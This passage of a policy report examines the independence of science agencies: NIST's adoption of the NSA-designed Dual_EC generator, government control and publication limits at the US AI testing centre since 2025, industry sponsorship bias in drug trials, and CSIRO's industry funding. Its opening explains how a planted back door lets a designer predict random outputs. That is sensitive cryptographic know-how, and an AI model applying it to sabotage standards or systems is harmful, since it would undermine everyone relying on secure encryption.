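2. A user's computer has the hidden state 5. Its output is 5 × 4 = 20, which an eavesdropper can see because some random numbers travel openly over the internet.
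3. The computer's next hidden state is 5 × 12 = 60.
4. The designer multiplies the 20 he saw by his secret 3 and also gets 60. He now has the hidden state, so he knows that the next output will be 60 × 4 = 240, and he can predict every output after that.

Anyone could divide 12 by 4 to find the secret number, 3, but nobody can do the equivalent division on an elliptic curve. Only the designer, or someone who steals the secret number, can therefore use the back door.

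The real generator discarded part of each output, so an eavesdropper had to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe an experiment in which they and others replaced the constants in several security products with a pair whose secret number they knew. Using 16 processors, they broke the weakest product's encrypted web connections in about two seconds. Other products took an hour or more.

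### How it got into the standard

The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied P and Q. It collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking codes, and helps protect American government systems. It has great expertise in encryption, and the law requires NIST to consult the NSA when developing security standards.

NIST had several warnings. In October 2004 one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked where Q came from. A colleague on an industry standards committee replied that it was in effect the public half of a key with a random private half. That private half would be the secret number in the example. The colleague added that the NSA had "kyboshed" generating Q another way and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In 2005 the committee, which included NIST, learned of the possible back door. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the constants in a secure,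 classified way.

Then in 2006 academic researchers showed that the outputs were not properly random. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more of each output, which would also have closed the back door. The NSA argued that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST added instructions for generating new constants but advised users against doing so, and products that needed government certification had to use the NSA's original pair.

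At a cryptography conference in August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen the constants in Dual_EC could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable. They didn't accuse the NSA of anything. NIST told a critic that it had no evidence that anyone knew such a number, and it kept Dual_EC in the standard.

In September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Times wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC. It also wrote that the agency had privately called its effort to spread the standard "a challenge in finesse". According to Bernstein and colleagues, Reuters reported that December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in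 one of its products.

Richard George, a retired NSA official, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the NSA wanted the slow, ugly algorithm for its own use, expected nobody else to choose it, and was happy for others to pick their own constants. The last point is hard to reconcile with the certification rule. There is strong evidence that the NSA had a back door, but no public proof, because nobody has published the secret number.

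### What the reviewers found

NIST stopped recommending Dual_EC within days of the 2013 reports and later asked for an outside review. Its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the modern form of the committee that had recommended Astin, recruited seven experts and published its conclusions and their individual assessments in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

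The experts disagreed somewhat about the NSA's role. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs in what NIST had shown him that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm. But they agreed that NIST had failed to use its own judgement. Felten repeated a remark by someone at NIST that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

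Felten blamed the failure partly on staffing. NIST had no experts in elliptic curves at the time, so it relied on the NSA's. It had also taken much of its standard from the industry committee, where members tended to accept a proposal from one insistent participant if it seemed harmless. NIST was supposed to make its own decisions but didn't re-examine every compromise the committee had made.

The formal relationship between NIST and the NSA was another problem. Under a 1989 agreement, a joint working group reviewed NIST's security techniques before publication. Either agency could take an unresolved disagreement to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could go up to the president. NIST could not act on the issue until it was resolved. Felten thought people might have read this as giving the NSA a veto. A 2010 agreement dropped the clause but kept the joint review.

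The committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. Its chairman doubted NIST had the resources to carry out all the recommendations and called the task "mission impossible", according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

### What NIST changed

NIST removed Dual_EC from a new draft of the standard in April 2014. In its formal response to the review, NIST (2015) said it had directed an extra $6 million to its work on cryptography and was rewriting its agreement with the NSA. It also promised to publish every comment on a draft standard, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to let people appeal if it broke its own procedures, but not on the ground that a standard was technically bad.

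NIST finalised its written rules for developing encryption standards in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. It committed to using open competitions when experts don't yet agree on the best approach, as it had already done to choose its main encryption standard. In a competition, NIST publishes the requirements and anyone may submit a design. Researchers around the world, including the rival entrants, then spend years trying to break the designs before NIST chooses. An unexplained constant would attract attention immediately, and the NSA would be one commenter among many. NIST warns that competitions are slow and expensive, so it can't use them for everything.

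The reforms didn't remove NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA, and classified advice could fall within the exception to NIST's promise to publish comments. There was also a suspicion that the NSA might have chosen weak elliptic curves for NIST's digital signature standard, so Felten wanted NIST to generate new curves in public. NIST replied that it knew of no attack on the existing curves, and it opened a consultation.

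### What outsiders could check

In 1953 the scientists who defended Astin could check the Bureau's finding themselves, because any competent laboratory could analyse AD-X2 and test it by treating half the cells in a battery, as MIT had done. Weeks's interference was also easy to see, because newspapers reported the dismissal within a week. Weeks's critics could therefore show that a politician had removed a director whose staff had done good work.

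Outsiders could check Dual_EC's design too, and they found the flaw six years before the Snowden reports. But they couldn't check how the NSA had generated the constants, and NIST treated the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. NIST could have avoided the question by generating new constants in a public procedure, which would have made the NSA's intentions irrelevant.

NIST appeared independent in most respects in 2006. A 2002 law made it responsible for civilian government security standards, and no minister had dismissed its director or blocked its publications. It had the authority to delete Dual_EC but chose not to. Its duty to consult and its lack of staff who could assess the advice weakened that independence. An agency in that position may let another body decide for it even when it needs no one's permission. Assessments of independence should therefore also cover whether an agency's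 staff have the expertise to reject outside advice.

Cutting ties with security agencies would also mean losing some useful advice, though. In the 1970s the NSA changed part of an earlier encryption standard, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Academic researchers later discovered an attack that the change protected against. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break.

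AI testers face a similar choice because much of the expertise on cyberattacks sits in intelligence agencies like the Australian Signals Directorate. Such an agency may know better than anyone which of a model's abilities are dangerous, but it may also prefer to keep some software weaknesses secret so that it can exploit them. If the testers also keep their methods and results private, as the US centre has done with its results since 2026, outside scientists can't spot a hidden interest or defend an honest tester whom a minister dismisses.

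### Whether trust recovered

Most scientists had sided with the Bureau throughout the AD-X2 dispute, so it did not need to regain their trust. Weeks changed his mind and became one of its strong supporters, and Astin stayed as director until 1969. Senator Thye told Astin that he would like him as a friend, but the final report of Thye's committee still treated the additive's value as unresolved.

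The Bureau ran something like the field test the senators had wanted. In 1953, at the request of the Academy's committee, it put additive into three cells of its own power supply, left three others untreated, and returned all six to ordinary use. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had 3.5% of the untreated cells' capacity. Six cells are too few to prove much, and the dispute was long over by the time the Bureau published the result in 1970.

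The evidence on Dual_EC is more mixed. Felten wrote in 2014 that cryptographers believed NIST had not wanted a back door and were willing to be convinced over time. NIST points out that American industry and other countries have widely adopted its standards, but this is weak evidence of trust because federal agencies have to follow those standards, and companies that sell to them have a reason to build the same encryption into all their products.

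NIST's new rules and staff don't prove that trust has returned. Two months after the agency finalised its new procedures, Bernstein (2016) gave a satirical talk on how to sabotage standards, *Standardization for the black hat*, in which he listed NIST and "our buddies at NSA" among his inspirations. He is only one critic, but a prominent one who had helped to show how the back door worked.

Researchers' voluntary choices are better evidence. In late 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to propose encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Teams from many countries spent years designing entries and attacking one another's, and NIST published the first resulting standards in 2024. Bernstein helped design one of them. He could take part without trusting NIST, because the designs and most of the attacks on them were public.

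## Government control of the US AI testing centre since 2025

When NIST published Dual_EC, it was responsible by law for civilian government security standards. Congress has never codified the responsibilities of the US centre, NIST's AI testing unit, as Transformer pointed out in July 2026, so an administration can change what the centre does, who runs it and what it publishes. The Trump administration has changed all of these since June 2025. Executive orders, NIST's web pages and named officials establish the new names, the new mission and the loss of two directors, but reports of an order to stop publishing and of a reporting line to the White House rest on journalists' unnamed sources.

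### A new name and mission

President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's guidance was voluntary.

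The centre's work changed less than Lutnick's statement suggested. It stayed inside NIST (NIST, 2025) and kept testing models under voluntary agreements. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Two technology trade associations also welcomed the change.

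The mission became more openly national. Besides guarding American companies against foreign regulation, the centre must now help to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. A French or Japanese laboratory might reasonably ask whom the centre's proposed standards would favour, though the new mission doesn't make its test results wrong. The change also showed how weak the centre's legal basis was, since one minister could change its mission with an announcement.

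### Public reports on Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration directed the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Between September 2025 and May 2026 the centre published two reports on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and one on a model from its competitor Moonshot AI. In the Moonshot report, published in November 2025, the centre found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but less capable than the leading American ones.

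This affected the centre's choice of tests. A government can reasonably ask its own laboratory to examine a rival country's products, and the plan did not tell the centre what to find. But readers who see only reports on Chinese models learn little about the American models that most of them use. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (Fortune, 2026), but had published only a few. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. So outsiders knew little about what the centre had found in American models even before it was ordered to stop publishing.

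### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as the centre's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said the White House had pushed him out because officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version, in which Burns was still completing his onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. Both accounts agree that the administration replaced him within days, but only the unnamed sources gave a reason.

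Burns's case differs from that of Allen Astin, whom a commerce secretary forced out in 1953 after Astin's staff found a battery additive useless. Burns had published nothing as director, so the government can't have been punishing him for a finding. But if the Post's sources are right, a quarrel with one developer helped decide who would run the tests on all developers' models. The reported concern was about Anthropic. One can fairly object to hiring a tester from a company whose models he will test, but that objection would apply equally to Burns's time at OpenAI.

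Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant on 8 November. An acting head who also runs the rest of NIST probably has less time and less reason to defend the centre than a permanent director would.

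### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a second, classified process for testing frontier models. The order covers only what models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. It gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the process as follows:

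1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
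4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model", relied on existing budgets and left the agencies' roles in developing the tests unclear.

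The order gives NIST a small advisory role. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, while designing the process, but the order does not list NIST among the officials the NSA's director must consult before deciding whether a model qualifies. Since November 2024 the centre had chaired a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with the NSA and CISA among its members. By May 2026 the taskforce included more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A month later the order put two of its members in charge of cyber testing, along with the Treasury.

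The order mainly affected one part of independence, the duty to consult. In the Dual_EC dispute, NIST had to consult the NSA but could have rejected its advice, whereas in the new process the NSA's director decides and can ignore NIST.

The centre can still lead unclassified evaluations, and the order doesn't cover biology or chemistry. The government can also defend giving cyber tests to the NSA, whose staff know how real attacks work. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

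### The order to stop publishing

The Journal published its report on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Its sources said officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. They said the centre would continue testing and sharing its findings with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

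The halt was not complete. On 17 July the centre released an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later it published joint results with UK AISI for Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. Either the instruction was narrower than the Journal's sources thought, or officials allowed exceptions for Chinese models. Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody has published the instruction.

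These two reports show what readers miss when the centre keeps its results private. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the centre's testers had written and that models were unlikely to have seen in training. The testers explained that they ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its own users. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup, and disclosed that scores on the maths tests fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

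Readers can check much of this because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests. But the software test behind the centre's disagreement with Z.ai isn't public, so readers have to take that result on trust. They also can't fully check the American models' scores in the same report, because the companies had turned off some safeguards for the centre that ordinary users can't turn off. On a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The centre was therefore still publishing cyber scores for American models in July, but only for comparison with a Chinese model.

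UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was also useful because it was quick. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, in time for companies to read them before then. They gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, while the two best publicly released models completed it six and seven times out of ten. The institutes also warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so success there did not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

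Criticism from Congress continued after the two July reports. On 13 August Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the departures of both directors and the blocking of reports. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing the findings the Action Plan had asked for on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on ability, security and safeguards but none on censorship. The halt therefore seems to have affected a subject the administration itself had chosen.

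The centre still publishes guidance on how to test, including a November 2026 draft on uplift studies. NIST also lists new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating models. An Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was therefore too broad in describing the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

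### A framework that outsiders can't read

Order 14409 gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for early access. They finished it that month, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

The administration could have a good reason to hide the threshold, since a developer that knew the exact score might train its model to fall just below it. But this wouldn't justify hiding the rest of the framework, such as what a company has to hand over, how the government protects it, and what happens if the testers find something alarming. Companies can presumably learn these terms when they join, but other countries' institutes and the American public can't, so they have no way to judge whether a company's participation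 means much.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) interprets the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outside expert can catch a mistake. NIST made a similar mistake with Dual_EC when it relied on NSA assurances that it could not check.

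The federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which work for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure facilities, should assess the standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. The government would not have to publish everything, and the assessments would involve people with the clearance and skill to find errors. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but their main customer is often the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from a determined sponsor.

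### Super intelligence, and the White House

In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By 30 September NIST had put the new term at the top of its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence*, and the centre took its current name, CAISSI. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

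Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one left the centre's mission largely unchanged. The new term, chosen by the president, is awkward for a measurement agency, whose scientists prefer to define their terms before measuring. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but NIST now also applies it to ordinary systems.

In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. A formal change would normally leave a document that Congress could ask to see. An informal one might mean a weekly phone call, or someone in the White House reading every draft, and the Associated Press did not establish which. White House review of drafts would affect the centre's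 right to publish and its choice of tests.

The centre's budget gives it little bargaining power. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer put the centre's total for 2026 at about $15 million, including money from a $10 million government loan spread over two years, and calculated that UK AISI had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million. Because the centre depends on a small yearly allocation and a temporary loan, it is hard for it to promise researchers a job in three years' time.

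Congress could strengthen the centre's budget and legal basis. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Committee members wanted more, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a spending ceiling. A separate draft by a Republican and a Democratic representative would authorise $100 million. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but officials might still be able to block its reports unless the law also gave it a right to publish.

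### The case for secrecy and closeness

Supporters of the new arrangements can point to real dangers. The Journal reported that the instruction to stop publishing followed growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers might learn from a detailed report which model to use or which safeguards fail. The NSA may also know about software weaknesses that it can't discuss without revealing how it found them.

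This is a good argument for withholding some details, such as working attack code and questions about making pathogens, but a weaker one for withholding scores. The Kimi K3 report showed defenders that a model could sometimes take over a weakly defended network without explaining how to do it. A published rule on what the centre withholds would help outsiders tell whether it was withholding results out of caution or to avoid embarrassment, at least if someone with clearance could check that officials were following the rule.

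Supporters also expect closeness to the White House to bring the centre influence and perhaps money. It lacked influence in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but its findings had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. With direct access to the White House, the centre might have had more influence.

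UK AISI shows that a testing institute can work well while close to government. It sits inside a ministry, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer credits it with more influence across government than its American counterpart. Its connections are public, and it publishes findings about models from the companies it works with, so outsiders can see whether its work has stayed honest while its staff advise ministers. The US centre may be getting closer to the White House just as it gives outsiders less to check.

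Critics of the halt include members of the president's own party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted the centre and the NSA to work together. He argued mainly that published findings help companies and other testers build better tests, and that the centre's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. This argument is more about the usefulness of the research than the centre's independence, and the White House can accept it without giving up any control. The two July reports on Chinese models would satisfy much of it.

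Nothing on the public record shows that officials have altered or buried a finding about an American model. But if they had, the present arrangements would make it hard for outsiders to find out. These arrangements wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the government is protecting American companies, and they also make it harder for honest officials to convince people.

### Setting norms without showing results

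The centre still influences how others test AI. Its guidance can succeed on its merits, because a tester in Seoul doesn't need to trust the White House to see why some questions should be held back for the final score. The guidance is also easier to scrutinise than a model's test results, since experts can read the whole argument and send comments.

But guidance persuades more people when they can see its writers follow it. Testers learn a lot from reading that a compressed model gave the expected score, or that a missing prompt lowered the score by several points. The international testing network wants evaluators to publish repeatable methods, but the centre can't press developers or foreign institutes to do the same with much conviction while it keeps most of its own tests of American models private.

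An evaluation norm also covers what counts as a pass. For cyberattacks, the order gave that decision to the NSA's director, who will use a classified standard. The centre can advise on how to run a test and report the score, but testers in other countries will have to decide for themselves which scores are dangerous. They may well adopt the centre's methods anyway, especially if UK AISI uses them in public reports.

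## Industry money and staff

An agency free from ministerial interference can still lose its independence to the companies it deals with. Capture is the steady shift of a public body's work towards the interests of an industry. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of it in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, such as rules that keep out new competitors. A public science agency does not make rules, but a company that wants regulators or customers to trust its product would gain a lot from a favourable finding.

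Capture is hard to prove because an agency may agree with a company simply because the company is right. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on preventing capture, want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry caused the move. Outsiders seldom have evidence of that quality, so they mostly argue about the ties that make capture possible:

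- fees and contracts, when a company pays the agency for research, advice or testing
- joint research, when both put money or staff into a project and both want it to succeed
- shares and royalties, when the agency earns more if the company does well
- donated computing, data or access, which the company can withdraw
- seats on committees and consortia, where company staff help to choose topics or draft guidance
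- staff who move from the company to the agency, or the other way.

The US centre's consortium gave seats to more than 200 organisations when it began in February 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best evidence on the effect of industry money comes from medicine, where thousands of trials address similar questions and most declare who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review found 75 papers that each compared the results of a set of drug or device studies by sponsor, covering more than 8,000 trials in total.

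The reviewers reported their findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common among studies sponsored by the manufacturer than among other studies. If 60 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
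| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might make no difference there. The other three results all point in the same direction, and the last is the most awkward for sponsors because it suggests that their studies' conclusions more often went beyond the data.

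Lundh and his colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients at random or followed them up. Sponsored studies more often hid from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. They concluded that standard checks for bias miss whatever causes the gap.

The choice of comparison probably explains part of it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same one. A doctor who already prescribes a good painkiller learns very little from a fair trial showing that a new one works better than a placebo.

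Sponsors can also shape a whole field by choosing its questions, even if each study is sound. The same article describes research projects paid for by the food industry, 40% of which looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food.

Lundh and his colleagues' evidence is limited because sponsors were not assigned to trials at random. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more good results without any bias. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. But the pattern also appears outside medicine. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of studies on soft drinks, juice and milk. None of the 16 intervention studies paid for wholly by the industry reported an unfavourable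 effect, while 7 of the other 19 did.

### Whether AI tests would show the same bias

AI tests give a sponsor at least as much room to shape the results as drug trials do. A developer could test whether its new model gives more help with chemical weapons than its previous one and truthfully report little change, when a minister wanted to know how both compared with an internet search. It could also run an uplift study too small to be conclusive, like the earlier example with 40 volunteers in each group, and truthfully report "no significant uplift", which a reader could easily take to mean that the model was safe.

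Drug companies nearly always want a trial to show a large effect, but AI developers want customers to see a capable model and regulators to see a harmless one, so the direction of any bias would depend on who was going to read the report. Other laboratories can also repeat an automated test in days, while a rival drug trial takes years. That should discourage exaggeration, at least for models that outsiders can use.

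The Cochrane review compared studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others. It didn't look at public agencies that take some company money under a contract protecting their right to publish. The ways sponsors tilt results very likely carry over to AI, but the 27% figure doesn't, and the review can't show how well an agency's safeguards work. The records of agencies that have taken company money are more useful for that.

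### CSIRO's outside earnings

In 1988 the Australian government told CSIRO to earn the equivalent of 30% of its spending from industry. Government contracts counted as industry income, which made the target easier to reach. The government used outside revenue to judge CSIRO's performance until 2002. In a submission to a Senate inquiry, CSIRO (2026) says the policy brought it closer to industry, but also quotes a book on CSIRO's history that describes a "rush to pull external dollars".

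In the 2024–25 financial year, CSIRO had revenue of A$1.554 billion, 59% of it from the government's annual grant. CSIRO earned most of the rest, but almost half of those earnings also came from Australian governments. Australian companies supplied less than 5% of total revenue, and their share of outside earnings has been shrinking since 2000. Their share is higher in some units, including Data61, which contributes to AI testing.

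Australian companies couldn't do CSIRO much financial harm by withdrawing their money, but they influence more spending than they contribute, because CSIRO often adds some of its own grant to a joint project. If a company offers A$1 million and CSIRO matches it, the company influences how CSIRO spends A$2 million. Stephen Rintoul, a delegate of the staff union, told the Senate inquiry that the share expected from partners had risen from 30% to 50% and then to at least 70%, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Funding and governance*. CSIRO answered that it has no fixed ratio for projects. Doug Hilton, its chief executive, said that CSIRO would have about half its 4,200 staff without outside revenue.

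This kind of funding puts the most pressure on research that no partner wants. In a union survey, half of the staff who responded knew of basic research that had no industry partners and might be affected by planned cuts. CSIRO scientist David Newth told the inquiry that teams without stable funding struggle to pay for publishing and sharing data, which makes their work harder for outsiders to check. The Australian Government has since promised CSIRO an extra A$387.4 million over four years from 2026–27.

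### Cotton

Australian cotton growers used to spray heavily against a caterpillar that had become resistant to many insecticides. The American company Monsanto had a bacterial gene that makes a plant poisonous to caterpillars. CSIRO bred this gene into its own cotton varieties, which suited Australian conditions, and growers first planted the modified cotton commercially in 1996. CSIRO therefore had a stake in sales of a crop that its scientists were also studying.

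The main danger for growers was that the caterpillars would become resistant to the new poison as well. CSIRO's insect specialists helped work out a plan to prevent this. Growers could plant Monsanto's first version on only about 30% of the cotton area, and had to keep patches of other plants where moths without resistance could breed. The limit held down sales for years. After a version with two genes arrived in 2003, Australian growers could plant it much more widely, and insecticide use fell sharply.

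The partnership doesn't seem to have softened CSIRO's advice. But this was an easy case, since resistant caterpillars would have ruined Monsanto's product too, and a separate regulator decided whether growers could use it. In 2005, CSIRO also published its finding that a genetically modified pea it had worked on for about a decade caused immune reactions in mice, and it dropped the pea. The pea was CSIRO's own project, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a partner's product.

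### Coal seam gas

Coal seam gas is natural gas trapped in underground coal. Companies drill into the coal and pump out water to release the gas, and sometimes fracture the rock with high-pressure fluid (fracking). As the industry spread through Queensland's farmland, many residents worried about their groundwater. In 2011 CSIRO set up the Gas Industry Social and Environmental Research Alliance (GISERA), which describes itself as a source of independent research for communities in gas regions (GISERA, 2025).

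GISERA lists its funders as CSIRO, the federal government, several state and territory governments, and four gas producers: Santos, Origin Energy, QGC and Australia Pacific LNG. The Australia Institute's *GISERA and conflict of interest* put the share of funding from Queensland's five main gas companies at over half. The institute is a think tank that opposes expanding the gas industry.

The longest-running argument has been about who chooses the research. The Australia Institute's *Independence Pay* (2016) pointed out that the industry held half the seats on the national committee, which set priorities and regional budgets. "Industry also sits at the table that decides the questions," the institute's researcher Matt Grudnoff told the Northern Daily Leader (*Gas research integrity questioned*).

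CSIRO replied within days in GISERA's *Australia Institute “discussion paper”* (2016). It said the national committee had five members from companies, three from CSIRO and one from government, but weighted the votes so that the companies together had as many as CSIRO, and the government's member could break a tie. It said companies held only 20% of the seats on the regional committees, which approved individual projects. CSIRO also said that companies had no right to change its reports, and that it published all public-good research after peer review.

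These were real protections, but a CSIRO study published in 2020 exposed a gap in them. It found that fracking had little effect on water and soil in Queensland's Surat Basin, and the federal resources minister announced that it had confirmed fracking was safe. Ogge (2020), also of The Australia Institute, objected that the researchers had studied six wells, all chosen by Origin Energy, in a state with about 19,000 others. A company can influence a study by choosing the wells, even if it never edits the report. Origin may have had innocent reasons for its choice, since researchers need wells where drilling is about to happen and an owner who will let them in. But because Origin picked the wells, readers can't tell whether they were typical.

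GISERA also gave the public a say through a seven-step selection process, which started from the risks residents saw and included workshops with residents, scientists and company staff (GISERA, 2017). Under an agreement that ran from July 2021 to June 2025, it had a new national committee with one company member, one federal government member and at least three independent members. GISERA's director, a CSIRO employee, had no vote, and no single party could end a project early unless another defaulted or went bankrupt. This arrangement is much better than the one critics attacked in 2016.

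To find out whether company money has shifted GISERA's findings, someone would have to compare them with studies of similar gas fields by researchers who had no company funding, as Lundh and his colleagues did with drug studies. So far, critics have shown only that the industry had opportunities to influence the research, and CSIRO has demonstrated that it removed some of them.

### The cost of nuclear power

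CSIRO's most heated recent dispute was about nuclear power and had little to do with company money. Each year CSIRO and the Australian Energy Market Operator publish GenCost, an estimate of what new power stations would cost. In 2024 the opposition wanted Australia to build its first nuclear power stations, which GenCost suggested would be expensive. In March the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, called the report discredited. Hilton replied in an open letter that he would defend CSIRO's scientists, and asked political leaders not to disparage science.

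CSIRO also used the report itself to respond to the criticism. It publishes a draft each year for comment, and the final version that May included large reactors for the first time, as some commenters had asked. CSIRO estimated that a 1,000-megawatt plant would cost about A$8.5 billion and warned that the first might cost up to twice as much. In the next draft, in December, it addressed the argument that reactors are better value because they last for decades. It found no unique cost advantage, because a company could build a shorter-lived plant twice for a similar cost.

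CSIRO was in a safer position than Allen Astin, whose own minister forced him out in 1953, because the opposition had no power over CSIRO's budget or leaders and the governing party liked the result. Ministers also seem to interfere formally only rarely. They have used their power to direct CSIRO's board twice since 2014, according to the Parliament of Australia. CSIRO's best protection was probably its open method, which let economists who disliked an assumption about how long a reactor would last change it, see how much the answer moved, and argue about particular numbers.

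### Paying for research in equal halves

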